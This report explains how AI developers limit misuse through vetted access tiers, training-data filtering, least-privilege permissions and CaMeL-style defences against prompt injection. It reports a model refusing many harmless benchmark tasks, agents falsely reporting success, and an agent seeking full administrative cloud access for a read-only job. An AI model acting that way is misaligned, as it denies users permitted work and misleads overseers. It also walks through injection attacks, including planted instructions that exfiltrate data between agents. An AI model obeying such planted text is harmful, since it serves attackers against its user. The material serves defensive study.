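| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its general models for some users and reserves specialised cybersecurity models for a smaller group. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, and according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they also go through a government ID check. Approval takes effect only when an administrator or the user switches Daybreak on, so a member's ordinary programming can stay under the standard safeguards.

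Public figures on how many people these programmes reach are old and incomplete. Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). These members are moving into the Specialized tier, which would reach 5,000 people if 200 organisations each filled all 25 places. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Both programmes may have grown a lot since then, but Anthropic alone counted hundreds of millions of users in June.

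A small programme can find many flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is several times higher, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The benefit depends on how many of these flaws the partners fixed before attackers found them, which the figure doesn't measure.

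### Access for biologists

Vetted access came later for biology. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, even on a new plan that required applicants to prove they led an academic or non-profit research group. It had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government. The *Life Sciences Verification Program* now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology.

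OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things. An institution can supply evidence of such controls far more easily than an independent researcher can.

### What vetting adds

Vetting helps most when an honest professional and an attacker would send the same text. In the earlier example, professionals sent 10,000 such requests and attackers sent 20, so each request had about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Suppose a vetting programme covers 9,000 of the professionals' requests and, by mistake, one of the attackers'. The chance that a request is harmful falls to about 0.01% inside the programme and rises to about 1.9% outside it. With the losses assumed earlier, the developer should answer the vetted requests and divert or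 refuse the rest.

The benefit depends on how many honest users the programme admits. If it covered only 3,000 of the professionals' requests, the other 7,000 would remain outside with 19 harmful ones. About 0.3% of these requests would be harmful, still enough to divert them all to a weaker model. The programme would stop nearly as many attackers but help a third as many professionals.

Vetting also gives the developer information it can use for other purposes. During the June suspension, Anthropic couldn't check the public's nationality, but it knew who its vetted users were. This knowledge probably made it easier for the government to let some American organisations return first.

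### Stolen accounts and insiders

A router that misses one harmful request still checks the next, but someone who takes over a vetted account gets the looser safeguards on every request until the developer or the account's owner notices.

The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of approved users. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. An organisation with 75 approved users then has about a 7% chance of at least one stolen account that year, and a programme with 5,000 users would have about five on average. The real rate could be much lower with good security, or higher because these accounts are unusually valuable to attackers.

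Both companies therefore set rules for how members log in. OpenAI requires individuals to use a security key whose credentials can't be copied to another device. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a model. Stricter rules already apply to the higher tiers.

Login rules don't stop an insider, who logs in legitimately. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and limits the number of users, so fewer people could abuse the access. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and misuse there may be harder for Anthropic to detect.

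The identity check can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It called the fault its own error. Vetting replaces many per-request classifications with one decision about the user, so a single mistake can affect months of work.

### Who is left out

The programmer who wanted an exploit to convince her manager would probably not qualify for help developing one. Exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, which accepts only organisations and is meant for teams whose main work is attacking systems. If she regularly did security work, she could apply for Defense access and might then get help confirming that the flaw is real.

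Small firms can have trouble providing the required paperwork. A testing company without a recognised accreditation, membership or recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work for a client. A skilled tester who started a business last month can't meet these conditions. The delay is also a problem, because even two days is a long wait for a company that has just discovered an intruder in its network.

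Some organisations may fail vetting for reasons unrelated to their skill. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Wrongly rejecting a firm could do it more harm than the delay from a mistaken fallback, because it could lose business if its competitors have access.

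The companies can reach some of these users by selling them results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos 5 for anything else. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike use the models on their customers' behalf.

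Customers never write a prompt for the scans, which removes most opportunities for jailbreaking. Some dual-use risk remains, because a list of flaws in a program would help someone who had stolen the code, although they would still need to write the exploits. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns and offers them only to Enterprise customers.

### Classifiers inside the programmes

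Vetting establishes who a person is, but a professional tester with permission to attack one company's systems may not have permission to attack another's. Anthropic requires someone to authorise each test in advance, but that rule applies to the organisation, and the model still receives only a claim that the test is authorised.

Both companies therefore keep some safeguards on vetted accounts. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities. It warns members that its classifiers may also block work their tier allows. OpenAI may still send an approved user's request to a fallback model if the request looks too risky or ambiguous.

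Classification is harder here than for the public models in one respect, because the classifiers have to distinguish permitted exploits from prohibited ransomware when the user is a Red Team member. Mistakes should still be less frequent overall, because far fewer of a vetted group's requests are harmful and the classifiers don't need to intervene in most of the work.

An agent also reads text that its vetted user didn't write. If an attacker plants instructions in a file that a security team is investigating, the agent may follow them under the team's looser safeguards. Malware analysts open files from attackers every day, so a check on what the agent reads and does is especially important for them.

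### Removing the knowledge from training

Vetting users leaves the dangerous capability in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep it out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

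The main filter had two stages, like Fable 5's router. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small text classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats, the models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much retraining as models withstood when researchers tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

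This resistance matters most for open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and for stolen weights. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded group could probably retrain on more. Users of a hosted model like Fable 5 normally can't retrain it, so the benefit there would be protection against jailbreaks, because rewording a request can't extract facts the model never learned.

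The experiment has two major limits as evidence about Fable 5. Its models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering is also likely to be less useful for cybersecurity. Writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, so a filter strict enough to prevent it could ruin the model's ability to program.

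### Who loses the knowledge, and how it can return

A model trained on filtered data lacks the same information whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a would-be poisoner, and verifying users can't restore it. The developer would need to train a second model on the missing documents to serve vetted researchers. Fable and Mythos share their weights, which avoids the need to train a second model.

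Filtering may therefore suit a fallback model better than the main one. If the model that receives flagged biology requests had never learned the dangerous material, diverting a harmful request would prevent more harm. Honest users diverted by mistake could still get good answers on other subjects. But the main model would still know the dangerous material, so a harmful request the router missed would be as dangerous as before.

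The filter is itself a classifier, so it can remove a harmless paper on vaccines or leave in a dangerous one. It has the advantage of running before release, when the developer has time to check its decisions and no attacker is sending it reworded requests. But correcting a mistake may require more training, whereas a developer can adjust a router's threshold in minutes.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Methods that suppress knowledge after training gave some protection against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

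An agent with a search tool can find a paper that was filtered out of its training data and read it during a task, so the user may not have to supply the information. A capable agent could then help apply the contents, much as a good chemist can follow an unfamiliar procedure. A developer who keeps the search tool still needs a classifier that reads search results and files as they enter the conversation, and another check on what the model writes from them.

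## Permissions set outside the model

Besides vetting users, a developer can limit what an agent can read and do, whatever the request. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when a model or classifier misjudges the request. For example, an agent with no connection to the payment system can't send money, however persuasive the message.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

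Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its job requires. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for agents that changes with the task, so that an agent may use only the tools and data required for its current task. An agent fixing the logout bug has to edit the project's files and run its tests, but it doesn't need the customer database or the programmer's email, so it gets no access to them and any damage stays inside the project.

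Even an honest user's agent needs such limits because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a stranger could send an email telling the recipient's assistant to forward all her messages to him. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that the attack works because the model receives the user's instructions and the email's text as a single stream of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another.

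A classifier that looks for hidden instructions has the same weakness as a risk router. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the other 1%. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

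### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that applies this principle. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads.

Suppose a user asks, "Send Bob the document he asked for. The details are in his last email." The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

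```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name     = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", email)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When a line needs information from the email, the interpreter calls the reading model, which can process text but has no tools. The interpreter stores the reading model's answers without showing them to the planning model.

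The interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. A policy for sending email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the user's contacts.

Now suppose an attacker emails under Bob's name, asks for the contract to be sent to a new address that belongs to the attacker, and adds an instruction to forward the payroll file there too.

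The instruction to forward the payroll file fails because the program has no forwarding step. The planning model never receives the email, so it can't add that step, and the reading model can't send anything.

The reading model may well return the false address as Bob's, and the program would then send the contract to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's original design. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from an email, so it fails the policy for recipients. The interpreter then blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

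The interpreter doesn't have to classify the email as suspicious or not. But it also stops the message if the real Bob sends a new address. Fixed rules still produce false positives, although these are easier to predict than a classifier's.

An attacker can still manipulate the system in some ways. The attacker's email could name a different document, and the system would send that document to the real Bob if he was allowed to read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar can change the email's content but not its recipient.

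### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. It also has 35 attack goals, which testers plant in the data the agent's tools return. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

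Later tests found the same protection but often a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A low attack success rate can even result from an agent doing very little. When *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, the agent usually retrieved the information but stopped before finishing the user's task.

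*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among a team of agents. Each agent ran CaMeL with its policies on tool calls switched off, so the results measure only the protection that fixed plans provide.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
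| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The stronger models lost less, presumably because they write better programs, but they also had less to gain. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this test the model lost 13 tasks for no measurable benefit. GPT-5.5 may still be unsafe without protection. Xiang and colleagues point out that current benchmarks use fixed attacks, while a real attacker would adapt to the system. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes.

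Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 52 of the 97 tasks as refused. This presumably includes any task the model refused either with or without CaMeL, since it completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL lowered its score only from 91.1% to 84.4%. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks. Fixed permissions don't prevent these mistaken refusals, because they come from the model or its classifiers.

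Most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before anyone knows what the data contains. If a user says "do everything on the to-do list in my email", the model can't plan the steps without reading the list. AgentDojo probably understates this problem, because by Xiang and colleagues' count only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy along the way. Programming requires such changes constantly. For example, an agent can't know which file causes the logout bug until it has run the tests and read the errors.

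With GPT-4o, CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### Attempts to loosen the plan

Several groups have tried to make fixed plans more flexible without giving attackers control. In *Kaer* (2026), the planning model can add steps after a failure. It receives only a standard failure message, so text from a malicious file can't reach it. But the system replans only when an agent reports failure. In some trials, agents reported success after producing an incomplete list of failing tests or a project that still didn't build, so the planning model received no failure message.

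Xiang and colleagues think that some security decisions will always need a learned model, for example to judge whether a proposed change of plan is reasonable. They would show that model only a short, structured description of the change, never the raw web page or email. This reintroduces a classifier, but it has a much narrower job than a risk router and gives an attacker much less text to manipulate.

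Nikolaou and colleagues instead improve the plan before it runs. Their example is a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after a person approves. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL stops at the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan first and shows the planning model an example of what would go wrong, so that the model can revise the plan. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close or escalate every incident. Because the method simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

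*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) criticises how CaMeL tracks trusted data. Suppose a program starts by marking a sender as "not a customer" and changes this only if an email says otherwise. If the email doesn't, the program skips that line, and the value keeps its trusted tag even though the email determined the outcome. An attacker could use such gaps to influence a decision that appears to be based on trusted data. Better tracking could close these gaps, but for now CaMeL's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

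Tracking is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) keeps planning separate from reading but doesn't attempt CaMeL's data policies, so its guarantee covers the agent's steps but not necessarily the values used in them.

### Simpler designs for narrower agents

An agent with a limited job may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, which they call patterns.

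| Pattern | How it works | What hidden instructions can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless they are in the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the document that contains them |
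| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted data | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data that passes between steps |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into, say, a database query and then deletes the message | The query, but not the wording of the reply |

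For example, a map-reduce agent could search a folder for invoices and email them to the accounts department. The agent could mistake a malicious file for an invoice, but that file couldn't make the agent send any other file.

The strictest patterns suit only simple jobs. A customer-service chatbot can work as an action selector that links to the last order or the password settings. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list only the dual LLM pattern. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

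### Approval by type of action

More commonly, the agent can read freely, but a person must approve anything that could cause damage. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) gives the example of GitHub's Copilot Chat, which uses read-only tools without approval but asks before using others. Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file.

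The software can apply this rule without judging what the request is about. The person approving the action has to make that judgement instead, and people seem to do it badly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

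Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But even people who caught three times as many of the commands would have missed more than half of them. A permission system that relies on human approval for hard cases may therefore be less reliable than a classifier.

Asking fewer questions might help. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about the approach rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans.

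Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent, Prudentia, that tries to plan around actions that would break a policy and asks for approval only when an action would break one. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, the system it builds on. The risk is that a user who vouches for an email also vouches for any instruction hidden in it.

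Kolluri and colleagues also think the usual comparisons are unfair to fixed rules. They note that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the undefended agents in these comparisons take risky actions without asking anyone. In real use, a person would have to approve many of those actions.

### When the answer is the danger

All these designs protect an honest user from other people. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system and its predecessors, including CaMeL, trust the user. If the user is the attacker, the planning model will write a program that does what the attacker wants.

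Tool permissions do little to prevent dangerous answers. A person who asks how to make a toxin more potent needs only the text of the reply. An exploit is also text, and a coding agent must be able to write files in its project. The developer could cut off the agent's network access to keep it from attacking servers, but the user could still copy the exploit and run it elsewhere. Stopping the agent from running programs would make exploits harder to develop, because it couldn't test them, but it also couldn't run the tests for the logout bug.

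Fixed permissions can replace risk routing for payments, deletions and leaks of private data, because the agent's own action does the harm. They can prevent dangerous answers about weapons and exploits only if the agent cannot write free-form answers, as with a chatbot that can only offer links. A general-purpose assistant still needs another way to withhold those answers.

### Who chooses the agent?

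A company might build one agent that reads email, another that searches customer records and a third that pays suppliers, each with only the permissions it needs. Someone or something must still decide which agent gets each request. If a language model decides, it is another router, and it could misread "sort out the Jones invoice" as an instruction to pay when the user wanted to dispute the bill.

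However, permissions limit the damage this router's mistakes can do. If the payment agent can send at most $500, and only to known suppliers, a wrong decision can't empty the account. By contrast, a harmful request that Fable 5's classifiers miss reaches the full model.

As with a risk router's misses, the more dangerous mistakes are harder to notice, because an agent with too much access may finish the task normally. The company can avoid some of these decisions by letting users pick the agent from a menu or by sending everything in the invoice inbox to the same agent.

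The dispatcher can also pass an attack from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database to email the data to an outside address. They then asked a dispatcher to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The dispatcher called a database agent and then a notification agent, and all three ran CaMeL without policies on tool calls.

The dispatcher and the database agent kept to their plans, but the dispatcher copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats messages from the dispatcher as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. A policy on recipients might have blocked this email, but only if the address was still tagged as untrusted after passing between agents.

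The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of such agents that reads untrusted data will have some request for which that data can change the plan. To prevent this, they send data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planning model can't read. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any model. The change lowered the share of tasks completed from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1, but barely affected Fable 5.

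### Permissions that are too broad

Permissions give little protection if people set them too loosely. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow programs such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

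Convenience explains much of this. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safer, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Governments have noticed the risk too. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), listed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, among the dangers of agents when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies.

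In one incident at Anthropic, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier, which checks each action, detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment.

Developers can find many of these faults before an attacker does by listing the actions an agent should never be able to take and trying each one from the agent's account. They can't test a risk router as completely, because nobody can list every way of wording a harmful request.
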